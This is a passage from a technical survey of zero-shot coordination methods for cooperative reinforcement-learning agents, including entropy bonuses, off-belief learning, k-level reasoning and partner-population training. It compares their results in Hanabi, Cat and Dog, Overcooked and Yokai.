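A stripped-down Cat and Dog, with no barrier and no option to leave, shows why this works. Suppose Alice uses "on" for cats with probability ½ + x and for dogs with probability ½ − x. When Bob sees the light on, guessing "cat" is then worth 40x more than guessing "dog". Under the bonus, training settles where the odds of two actions depend on the difference in their values divided by α, so Bob guesses "cat" with probability ½ + y, where

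$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{20x}{\alpha}\right) \le \frac{10x}{\alpha}.$$

Alice's reply to Bob's lean follows the same formula. At α = 5, if Alice happens to lean 10 percentage points toward one code, Bob responds with a lean of 19 points, Alice then leans 32, and they settle on that code. At α = 20, the leans shrink from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.5. Above α = 10, every lean shrinks toward zero, whichever code it favours.

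Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training ends at the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries. The proof begins with a bonus so large that rewards hardly matter. Training then has only one resting point, meaning a policy that further training leaves unchanged, and it is the uniformly random policy. As the relative weight of the rewards rises from zero, this point moves smoothly and at first remains the only one. Relabelling a resting point always gives a resting point, so when there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, which makes it equivariant. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't require knowing the symmetries.

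The theorem applies to an idealised learner that stores a separate number for each action after each history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy, finite steps of real training, but Forkel's team withdrew that result after finding a mistake in the proof. They still conjecture that the result is true. The theorem also requires that the bonus reward entropy only at the current step, as in PPO. If the bonus also rewarded agents for reaching situations where they can be unpredictable later, increasing it might give them a reason to favour one code over another.

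A policy trained with this much entropy often plays badly because it keeps choosing poor actions. To remedy this, the policy always takes its most probable action after training. Once training has converged, that action also has the highest estimated value, and the resulting policy is still equivariant.

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with PPO and a recurrent network, using four runs per setting (five for some five-player settings). They compared α = 0.01 with α = 0.05, or with α = 0.08 for five players.

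| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

When Chirra and colleagues retested the two-player agents, the inter-seed cross-play score was 15.63 with the low coefficient and 24.43 with the high one. Forkel and colleagues had chosen 0.05 because it did best in a first round of tests, then trained new agents for the final comparison, so the result isn't due to picking lucky runs.

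Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus before separate runs agreed. Forkel's team think this is because such agents can use only the latest observation and so depend on very specialised codes. Bard and colleagues had suggested that lack of memory may have made agreement easier for their Rainbow agents, by leaving fewer strategies on which separate runs could differ.

### What the bonus costs

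Eccles and his co-authors found that an entropy bonus made it harder for agents to start communicating. The stripped-down Cat and Dog game shows why, since the light never acquires a meaning when the bonus is above the threshold. Hanabi agents can still use the literal content of hints, but a large bonus can hurt performance in games where good play depends on actions that a partner must carry out reliably.

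Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Cat and Dog in which Bob receives 1 point for leaving. At α = 8.5, Bob still acts so randomly during training that he correctly names an animal in plain view only about 69% of the time, so showing it to him is worth about 6.5 points instead of 10. If removing the barrier deducts 3 points, Alice still gains by doing it. If it deducts 8, she expects to lose about 1.5, so she leaves for 1 point, even though removing the barrier would earn 2 once both players stopped acting at random. A smaller α would make Bob reliable enough, but the players would then settle on a code for the light.

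Another example is a game with three options, where matching on either of the first two earns 3, matching on the third earns 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. Strangers should choose the third. During high-entropy training, the partner picks all three options with similar frequency, so the first two look better, and the final policies split between them and average a reward of 1.5. The ten-lever game has the same structure. If a partner pulls every lever about equally often, the 0.9 lever looks slightly worse than the rest, so high-entropy agents would choose among the other nine and earn 0.11. Other-Play learns to choose the third option in the first game and the 0.9 lever in the second.

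The same trade-off appears in Yokai, a larger game. With nine cards and perfect memory, ordinary PPO agents average 7.5 with their own partners (self-play) and 1.6 in inter-seed cross-play. A higher entropy coefficient raises cross-play to 4.1 and leaves self-play at 7.5. Other-Play reaches 4.8 in cross-play and 6.6 in self-play, but scores 0 even in self-play when the players have to remember the cards themselves. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by raising α so far that the agents no longer learned to play well.

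In Hanabi, high-entropy agents from separate training runs agree almost perfectly, but not on the conventions that people use. When paired with bots trained on human games, they average 11.64 points, compared with 13.60 for ordinary PPO agents.

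## Training agents to read actions literally, then one inference at a time

Other-Play and high-entropy training make separate runs more likely to agree, but neither stops an agent from finding hidden meanings in its partner's moves. An Other-Play agent could still take a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains an agent that makes no such inferences, and can then add them back one step at a time.

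### One policy for the past, another for the future

The method uses two policies. The agent interprets everything that has already happened as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had chosen the moves. It expects the policy it is learning, π₁, to choose all the moves still to come. The value of action a after history h is then

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h, a) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)\,\Big(R(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]\Big),$$

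where τ is a possible full record of the game so far, s is its current state and τ′ is the record one step later. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h, a)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h, a')/T\big)}$$

The temperature T controls how strongly. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action.

The first base policy picks actions uniformly at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the agent learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee, for instance that a card called green is green. The agent knows that its partner will interpret the agent's moves in the same way, but it can still give useful hints because the partner will make good use of the facts in them.

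### Computing the target in an imagined game

In a very small game, a program can calculate these values exactly by working backwards from the last move, but Hanabi is far too large for that. Another option is to let π₀ play up to some step, switch to π₁, and learn only from that step. But a random π₀ soon loses all three lives, so the agent would almost never train on the later positions that good players reach.

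Hu's team instead let π₁ play the whole game and change how they compute the training target. They first train a belief model, a recurrent network that has watched π₀ play and learned to guess a player's own hand from that player's history. It guesses one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest, and takes its earlier guesses into account. Training π₁ then works like this at each turn:

1. The agent chooses an action a_t in the real game.
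2. The belief model draws a hand that the agent might be holding if π₀ had made all the past moves.
3. The program copies the game, puts the imagined hand in place of the real one and carries out a_t in the copy, for a reward r′_t.
4. The partner sees the imagined hand and replies using the current π₁, for a reward r′_{t+1}.
5. The program computes the target from the copy, and moves its estimate of Q(h_t, a_t) towards it:

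$$y'_t = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(h'_{t+2}, a)$$

6. It discards the copy, and the real game continues from a_t.

This is the ordinary two-player Q-learning target with imagined quantities in place of real ones. Hu and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 a fictitious transition.

Redrawing the hand stops private codes from forming. In self-play, if "red" hints happen to coincide with the partner's newest card being playable, the agents can learn to use the hint as a code for playing that card. In the imagined game, the partner's newest card is playable only as often as the literal information implies, so playing it after a red hint brings no extra reward.

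Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning agents would still develop conventions even if they were given the literal probabilities for their cards as an input, because their targets would still come from the real hands.

### Cat and Dog again

In Cat and Dog, suppose that early in training Alice turns the light on for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs. If Bob uses ordinary Q-learning, guessing "cat" when the light is on earns him 8 on average, so he learns her code. With off-belief learning, the program redraws the animal before scoring his guess. The new animal is a cat only half the time, so the guess earns 0 on average, and Bob learns to leave for a reward of 0.5 instead.

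Alice can see the animal, so nothing is redrawn on her turn, but her target depends on Bob's reply. Turning on the light therefore earns her only 0.5, and she learns to remove the barrier, which earns her 5. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains the method with a similar game, in which Alice eventually stops sending free messages and gives up some reward to show Bob a card.

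When Hu and colleagues mixed separately trained pairs, self-play agents scored 10 or −10, while off-belief agents scored 5 in every pairing.

They also tested cognitive hierarchies, a model from behavioural economics in which each level of player trains a best response to the levels below, starting from a random player. Level 1 is the same as in k-level reasoning, so Alice leaves the game for a reward of 1. A level-2 Alice who expected only level-1 Bobs ought to remove the barrier, because a level-1 Bob names an animal he can see. But in the experiment, the higher levels went straight to light codes that differed between runs, possibly because a Bob who trains with an Alice who always leaves hardly ever gets a turn, so his interpretation of the light depends on noise.

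### Four theorems

Hu and colleagues prove four results for turn-based games with a limited number of moves.

**A given base policy and temperature produce exactly one new policy.** Histories only get longer, so the program can order them from last to first. An action's value depends on the fixed base policy and on values at later histories, which the program has already computed. The learner never has to choose between two equally good codes. Designers who train separately should therefore get the same agent, and their agents should score as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The positive temperature matters because it gives tied actions equal probability. The Hanabi agents instead take the action with the highest estimate, so small errors can still make two runs choose different actions when the estimates are nearly tied.

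**The new policy scores at least as well in self-play as the base policy, apart from a small loss due to the temperature.** Suppose a team plays π₀ throughout, and π₁ then replaces it at the last move, then at the last two, and so on back to the first. At each step, π₀ played every move before the newly replaced one, so the agent's belief at that move is correct and choosing a high-valued action can't lower the average score. Once every move has been replaced, π₁ plays the whole game, so the guarantee holds even though the final agents have false beliefs about each other's past moves.

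The paper gives T/e, about 0.37T, as the maximum loss per move from the temperature. That bound is correct for two actions but too low for three or more. For example, if one action is worth 0 and two others are worth −1.4T, the formula for π₁ loses 0.46T on average. With n actions, the loss never exceeds T ln n, which also approaches zero as T does, so the theorem still holds with a larger constant.

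**If repeating the procedure stops changing the policy, the players are in equilibrium.** The base policy and the new policy are then the same, so the agents' assumption about the past is now true. At every history, neither player can gain by deviating alone, again apart from a small temperature term. The equilibrium may not be the best one. In Cat and Dog, removing the barrier is an equilibrium worth 5, although a shared light code would earn 10.

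**A base policy that ignores private information leads to the best possible literal play as T approaches zero.** Any such policy cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving only the literal belief, so it gives the same result as the random policy.

The last theorem does not quite apply to Hanabi. A hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the receiver's hand. A hand with three colours and two ranks allows five hints, and one with five colours and five ranks allows ten. If a partner picks uniformly among legal hints, a hint that is legal for both hands is twice as likely when the receiver holds the first, so it reveals a little more than its literal content. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) tested three simple players with this kind of partner. The players' cards failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than literal information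 predicted, so the extra information is small.

### Adding inferences in Hanabi

An agent trained on a random base policy is called level 1. To get level 2, the designer uses level 1 as the base policy, trains a belief model on level 1's games and repeats the procedure. A level-2 agent therefore assumes that its partner has been making sensible moves and sharing useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. A level-3 agent assumes that past moves came from a level-2 agent, and so on.

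Hu's team trained each of the four levels five times. They tested the agents with copies of themselves, with agents from other training runs, and with three unfamiliar partners: Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that hints ranks; Color Bot, which hints colours; and Clone Bot, a network that imitates people who play on the site Board Game Arena. A game scores zero if the players lose all their lives.

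| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

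Level 1 scored almost 21 points without using conventions, and its runs were nearly interchangeable. It knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. For another 28% it knew only the rank, but inspection showed that these cards were usually safe whatever their colour, such as a 1 at the start of the game. Its frequent hints used up the team's tokens, and late in the game it sometimes risked a spare life by playing a card it knew nothing about.

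The conventions at higher levels develop from level 1's habits, so they have a traceable origin, unlike self-play conventions that develop from random early habits. To get its partner to play a card, a level-1 agent names the colour first in some positions and the rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to let the partner know that a card is playable. The order therefore carries information about the hand, which the next belief model learns. Level 2 uses this information, level 3 learns from level 2, and the conventions become more elaborate.

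Most of the gain with Clone Bot comes at level 2. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar pattern when they compared how far agents' and people's plays beat the literal odds in each situation. The average difference between agents and people was 15.9 percentage points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. For conventions that people and agents shared, level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2. This fits experiments in economics, which typically find that people reason one to three steps deep. However, agents at every level failed to learn the human convention of using hints that point to a card other than the one they touch.

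Whether higher levels help also depends on the partner. From level 2 to level 4, scores rise by three points with Color Bot but fall by 1.5 with Rank Bot. Further reasoning made the agents' conventions more specific, and the resulting conventions happened to be closer to Color Bot's.

With three players, separate level-4 agents averaged 23.02 together, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play agents. But level 2 did best with Clone Bot, scoring 14.09 to level 4's 13.88. Meta AI reports that many Hanabi players found off-belief agents more intuitive than earlier ones, but it gives no figures.

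Fukushima and colleagues tested the released agents again in 2026 and got results close to the published ones. Levels 1 to 4 scored 21.09, 23.45, 23.97 and 24.05 in self-play, and a fifth level that the original paper did not report scored 24.16. Separate level-1 agents averaged 20.90 when playing together.

### How k-level reasoning differs

In k-level reasoning, the simplest cognitive hierarchy, agents at each level learn a best response only to the level just below. The level-1 agent assumes that its partner's past and future moves are random, whereas off-belief learning assumes this only of past moves. In Hanabi, a partner that moves at random will ignore every hint and waste the team's lives, so the agent has little reason to give hints. Level-1 agents average 3.64 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 20.92 for level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning.

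In games where players take turns and see everything, they have no private information to infer from past moves, so off-belief learning finds the best policy at level 1. K-level reasoning, by contrast, may need as many levels as the game has moves, because each level adds only one more move of sensible play.

Early attempts to use k-level reasoning in Hanabi did badly. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the problem to training one level at a time, with each level trained for 24 hours and then frozen. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, because it had learned the quirks of one fixed partner. It lost all three lives in 19.8% of games with the unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with its training partner. In over 90% of the lost games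 that the researchers checked, it gave a positive value to the play that lost the last life and negative values to safe alternatives.

Their remedy was to train all five levels at once. Each level regularly fetched the latest copy of its partner from a central server, so the partner kept changing. All the agents also started out close to random. A partner whose habits vary reveals less through its choices, so a belief model trained on snapshots of a changing level-1 agent was less certain about the hidden cards than one trained on the final version alone. The higher levels therefore had to rely more on literal information.

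Cui's team also trained an agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy, mostly to its top two levels. The table gives results for level 5 and for this agent.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| k-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| each level responds to all lower levels, all at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
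| best response to the k-level hierarchy | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Level-5 agents trained at the same time as their partners lost all three lives in only 0.6% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. Changing the training schedule raised cross-play scores by about five points without changing the method's basic idea. The best-response agent also scored about 17 with both Rank Bot and Color Bot, so its results with the two bots were more even than those of level 4 of off-belief learning.

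It isn't clear which method works better with Clone Bot. Cui and colleagues list 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning and 16.59 for their own method, but the original off-belief learning paper gives 16.76. In cross-play, off-belief learning is about half a point ahead.

### How rational speech acts differ

The rational speech act model also starts from a literal listener and adds reasoning in steps. Level 1 of off-belief learning has both a listener who takes words literally and a speaker who chooses words for that listener. At level 2, the listener assumes the speaker was at level 1.

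In the earlier example, a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. At a temperature near zero, a level-1 speaker who means the circle always says "circle" rather than "blue", because a literal listener will then always choose correctly. A level-2 listener who hears "blue" is therefore certain that the speaker means the blue square, while the listener in the rational speech act model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. The difference comes from how strictly the speaker picks the best word, and a higher temperature would reduce it.

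Rational speech act models mostly describe a single exchange in a simple task. In Hanabi, one move may give a hint, help towards a higher score and use a shared resource, and its effects may not appear until ten turns later. Off-belief learning handles this by using a neural network to estimate the value of the rest of the game.

### Limits of the guarantees

The uniqueness theorem requires players to take turns. Suppose two players press left or right at the same moment and earn 1 if they match. There are no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play, and separate runs may settle on different sides. The designer can restore uniqueness by putting the moves in an artificial order and hiding the first move from the second player. With a random base policy, the second player then expects left and right equally often and has no reason to prefer either, so the players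 match only half the time. In other games, the designer's choice of order may change the policy.

The training method also needs a simulator that can copy a game partway through and replace its hidden state. That is easy for a card game on a computer, but not for a robot that learns by working with people. K-level reasoning needs only ordinary play with agents from the level below.

Even a perfectly trained literal agent can misread a partner who uses conventions. If a skilled partner doesn't hint at a card, that is often a sign that the card isn't playable, but a level-1 agent ignores this evidence. Fukushima and colleagues looked at cards that a level-1 agent played although no hint had ever touched them. These plays failed about 12 percentage points more often than literal information predicted when the agent played with a copy of itself, and about 19 points more often when it played with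 a level-5 partner. They made up only about 4% of the agent's plays with either partner, but each failure loses a life.

In practice, runs also drift apart as levels are added. In Cat and Dog, exact calculation would give the same policy at every level, because the level-1 policy treats cats and dogs alike, so a level-2 Bob still learns nothing from the light and Alice goes on removing the barrier. Yet the trained agents began to disagree at higher levels. Hu and colleagues explain that estimates for rare situations are noisy, and that each level amplifies the noise from the level below. They suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation. In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4.

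These tests vary only the random seed, but designers who agreed on a method would each write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that differences in code had no meaningful effect on Other-Play in Yokai, but they leave open whether the same is true of off-belief learning.

### Training on other players' games

Part of the drift comes from the belief model, which is trained on games played by one level but used on games played by the next. The mismatch is greatest at the start, when a model trained only on games between random players, who score close to zero, has to predict hands in games that reach 20 points. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes two remedies.

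The first trains the belief model on situations that the next level reaches. The model must still interpret every move as the base policy's, and training it directly on the next level's games would instead teach it how that level behaves. The program therefore draws an imagined hand at each step, lets the base policy choose the next move in the imagined game, and trains the model on the result. The next level chooses moves only in the real game. Half of the training games use this procedure.

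The researchers gave Hanabi teams two lives instead of three to make the problem easier to see. In one version, they also stopped the software from rejecting imagined hands that contradicted known hints. Without that check, the ordinary belief model gave a valid hand on about 83% of turns while level 1 was training, compared with over 99.5% for the improved model. The improved model raised the level 1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15. The gain was smaller with the check in place, from 20.17 to 21.05.

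The second remedy trains the agent in games with a different partner. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent would learn that partner's private habits. Here, the program still redraws the hand according to the base policy and uses the agent's own policy to choose the partner's reply in the imagined game, so the agent sees unfamiliar situations without learning new conventions from them.

In standard Hanabi, the researchers paired each level with its neighbours during training and gave the belief models a wider range of games. They trained all the levels at once, so the results for plain off-belief learning differ slightly from the original ones.

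| Level | Cross-play, plain | Cross-play, with neighbouring levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.30 |

Plain off-belief learning gets slightly worse after level 3, while the modified version keeps improving. The modified version's best score is close to the 24.45 that high-entropy training reached in two-player Hanabi.

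The same technique can use records of a specific partner's games. Given 3,200 games played by Clone Bot, the average score with that bot rose from 16.19 to 16.64. Given the same number played by Rank Bot, the average score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66, but this gain is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. With each bot, about a quarter fewer games ended because of the agent's own misplays. Cui and colleagues describe both remedies as heuristics that do not converge to exact solutions.

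An off-belief agent also interprets moves the same way throughout a game. If Bob uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" five times in a row, a person playing with him might catch on and start using the same signal, but the agent will keep interpreting his hints according to its base policy. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, and say that fundamentally new methods are needed to reproduce this.

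## Training with many partners and adapting to a new one

An agent can also learn to cope with unfamiliar conventions by practising with many different partners. The designer builds a set of partners P, then trains one agent to earn as much as possible with partners drawn from it:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\big[J(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

The training target keeps its usual form, but the partner whose moves help determine it is drawn from P at the start of each game. The agent usually has a recurrent network, so it can infer from the partner's early moves which partner it has. This takes time, and *ConventionPlay* notes that such an agent may earn less reward with a given partner than one trained for that partner alone.

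Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) observe in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that ad hoc teamwork, the task of joining a team of unknown agents, amounts to finding this best response. Zero-shot coordination differs because the partner's designer is also trying to build an agent that works with strangers. In the ten-lever game, a best response to self-play partners never pulls the 0.9 lever, which is the better choice only if more than about 11% of partners pull it.

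### Making partners who differ

Fictitious Co-Play, introduced in 2021, fills the set of training partners with self-play agents from different seeds and with checkpoints saved partway through each run. The checkpoints are weaker players, so the agent also learns to play with beginners. Lucas and Allen (2022) point out in *Any-Play* that nothing in the method makes the runs differ in style. If nine of ten runs in Cat and Dog happened to use "on" for cat, the best response would be to adopt that code and lose 10 points whenever the agent played with the tenth partner.

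Other methods reward partners for being different. Trajectory diversity trains the whole set together and favours members whose games unfold differently. According to Lucas and Allen, its designers had to change the rules of Hanabi to make the computation feasible. Maximum-entropy population training gives each of the n members the reward

$$R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(i)}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

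which pays more for actions that few members would take. If all four Alices in a set turn the light on for cats, doing so earns no bonus. If only one of the four does, it earns α log 4, or about 1.4α. The main agent then trains most often with the members it finds hardest to work with. A third group of methods, including LIPO and CoMeDi, looks for policies that score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other.

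GAMMA (2024) trains a generative model on records of many partners' play. Sampling from the model then produces new partners, including some whose play falls between that of recorded partners.

Training a large set of partners takes a lot of computing resources if each one has its own network. ScaPT, the method Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, puts the whole set into one network, with a shared body and a small decision module for each member. When one member takes an action, ScaPT lowers the value that the other modules give to the same action in the same situation. Without this penalty, the members soon chose the same action almost every time. When the penalty was weighted too heavily, they became worse at playing with copies of themselves and no more diverse.

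Hui and colleagues tested three methods in five-player Hanabi, all using the shared network. The table gives their average scores when playing with agents trained by ordinary self-play methods.

| Partners in the set | Trajectory diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Every method improved when the number of training partners rose from two to five and got worse when it rose from eight to fifteen. All the models trained for the same number of epochs, so agents with fifteen partners may have had too little practice with each. In two-player games with five partners, ScaPT scored 15.95 and maximum-entropy training scored 15.64, a difference far smaller than the reported error of about 3 points. ScaPT's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. On the researchers'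 server, the older methods in their original form could fit only one partner in memory for the five-player game.

### One partner with many styles

Lucas and Allen get variety from a single partner. In their method, Any-Play, the program draws a number z at the start of each game and shows it to one player, the specialiser. The other player, the accommodator, has to guess z from what it sees. Both receive

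$$R = R_{game} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o),$$

where q(z | o) is the probability the accommodator gives to the true number after observation o. The specialiser therefore learns a recognisable style for each number, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator takes part in the Hanabi tests.

In Cat and Dog, the method's success depended heavily on the number of styles. With four, ten separately trained pairs all found the policy worth 5, in which Alice removes the barrier. With two, three, five or six, some mixed pairs still failed. Alice has exactly four actions, and Lucas and Allen had set λ high enough that guessing z took priority. She therefore used her action to announce z and could not also tell Bob which animal was there, so Bob learned to trust only what he saw behind the barrier. In a larger game, a designer could hardly count on the number of styles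 matching the number of actions in this way.

The Hanabi experiments used 128 agents from nine algorithms, and every pair played 2,500 games, almost 41 million in all. The last column covers agents from three algorithms not designed to work with unfamiliar partners.

| Agent | Self-play | Same algorithm, other runs | Other algorithms | Ordinary self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
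| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| the same with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| the same with Any-Play instead | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Any-Play did best when paired with agents trained by other algorithms, though most of its gain over plain SAD came from card prediction. Off-belief agents did worst, even though they agreed almost perfectly with each other. Hui and colleagues found the same weakness when off-belief agents averaged 3.80 with another pool of self-play agents.

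These averages depend on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 92 are based on one algorithm, value decomposition networks, which trains a team by adding up its members' action values. Off-belief agents did much better with Clone Bot, which imitates people. Chirra and colleagues argue more generally that a varied set of unseen partners need not resemble the partners an agent will meet.

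### A different interpretation or a worse player

An agent may score poorly with a new partner because they interpret signals differently, because one of them plays poorly, or because the partner's actions lead to situations unfamiliar to the agent. Training with more partners may help in each case, but only the first problem requires partners that use different conventions.

*ConventionPlay* offers a way to allow for weak partners. It divides a team's score by the best score that anyone could get with that partner:

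$$\eta(\pi, \pi') = \frac{J(\pi, \pi')}{\max_{\hat\pi} J(\hat\pi, \pi')}$$

In Cat and Dog, a Bob who always leaves is a poor partner because no Alice can earn more than 1 with him. An Alice who leaves at once gets η = 1. A Bob who uses the reverse light code is a good partner for a different Alice, who could earn 10 with him, but an Alice who signals in the usual code loses 10, so her η is −1.

Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show that a clash of conventions is hard to tell from a lack of experience. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of its own two bulbs. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so her partner, Bob, can identify it without an agreed code. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained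 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random identified the animal correctly with every partner. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, no single interpretation of the light works with both kinds of Alice.

The same team used this distinction to test the original Overcooked. They repeatedly let ten agents play with each other, saved every tenth state of those games, and started later self-play games from the saved states. The agents never trained together, so they couldn't have learned a common code from each other. Their average scores when paired with agents from other runs still rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another.

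Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, found that training with a partner that sometimes moves at random can also help in Hanabi. After ordinary self-play, they replaced 20% of the partner's moves with random ones for the last fifth of training. The average score with partners from other training runs rose from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning and from 7.70 to 11.38 for value decomposition. SAD's gain with such partners was smaller than its margin of error, but its score with agents trained by other algorithms rose from 11.32 to 13.19. Apart from the random moves, the partner was still a copy of the learner, so the agent made these gains without seeing a coherent alternative convention.

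Yu's team also measured how often an agent's training partner and its test partner would choose the same move in the same situation. Across 900 pairings, this similarity correlated with the score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the algorithm. Thirty of the pairings matched an agent with itself, which must raise the correlation a little. The result suggests that adding training partners helps mainly when some of them resemble the partners the agent will meet.

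### Kitchens that need a code formed during play

Overcooked V2 tests whether practice with a set of partners is enough when the right signals change from one partner to the next. Gessler and colleagues compared Other-Play with three other methods in its six main kitchens. The first column of scores is for self-play agents paired with their own training partners, and the other columns are averages for agents paired across different runs of the same method.

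| Kitchen | Self-play, own partners | Self-play | Self-play with saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button reveals recipe, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| button reveals recipe, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| delivery signal only, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| delivery signal only, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| partner's choices only, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
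| partner's choices only, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

The two kitchens with only a delivery signal require the cooks to form a code while they play. Even strangers could do this. The cook who sees the recipe might put an onion on the counter, the other would try a recipe, and both would learn from the result what the onion meant. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest of the four methods in these kitchens, but only 6 and 23. Language models that write policies as code have since done far better in all six kitchens.

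Fictitious Co-Play agents also did badly with copies of themselves, scoring between 22 and 95. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy is an unfamiliar kind of partner for such an agent, and note that their set of training partners was small. The agent had trained only with partners that had fixed policies, so it had to adjust to them. Two copies may each wait for the other to show what to do.

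### Learning a new partner's habits

An agent that meets a new partner already knows the rules of the game, so ideally it would only need to learn the partner's conventions. In 2021, Shih and colleagues proposed splitting the network into one part that learns the task and is shared across partners, and another that learns each partner's conventions. In Cat and Dog, the first part would hold the payoffs and the fact that removing the barrier shows Bob the animal. The second would only need to hold the light code this Bob uses, which the agent could learn from a single game.

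Standard Hanabi agents learn new partners far more slowly. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, let trained agents continue training with partners that stayed fixed. They measured adaptation regret, the total number of points agent i loses over T games compared with the best score C*_j possible with partner j:

$$R_T(i, j) = T\,C^*_j - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C^t_{ij}\Big]$$

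In practice they set C*_j to 25, the maximum score in Hanabi. The measure reflects both the score in the first game and later improvement. An agent that always scores 15 adds 10 points of regret per game. One that scores 5 in each of its first 100 games and 20 after that has lower total regret only after 300 games.

Nekoei and colleagues chose test partners that were strong players but scored badly with one another. They required strength because random players also score badly together. The agents needed millions of games to adapt fully. Off-belief agents ended with higher scores than plain independent Q-learning agents, but they learned no faster. With the most varied partners, the two started with similar scores, the plain agents were ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agents passed them only after about 200,000. Settings such as the learning rate and the number of games run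 in parallel made a large difference, but even with tuning, adaptation took at least thousands of games, too many for a person playing with one of these agents to see any improvement.

### Leading as well as following

The other possibility is to learn in training how to adapt, and then do so within a single game without changing the network. *ConventionPlay* trains agents for partners who may be able to adapt too. It builds them in three steps:

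1. Train many agents by self-play, have them all play each other, and group those that score alike with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
2. Train a second set of agents, each as a best response to only some of the groups. These partners can follow several conventions, but never all of them.
3. Train the final agent as a best response to both sets together.

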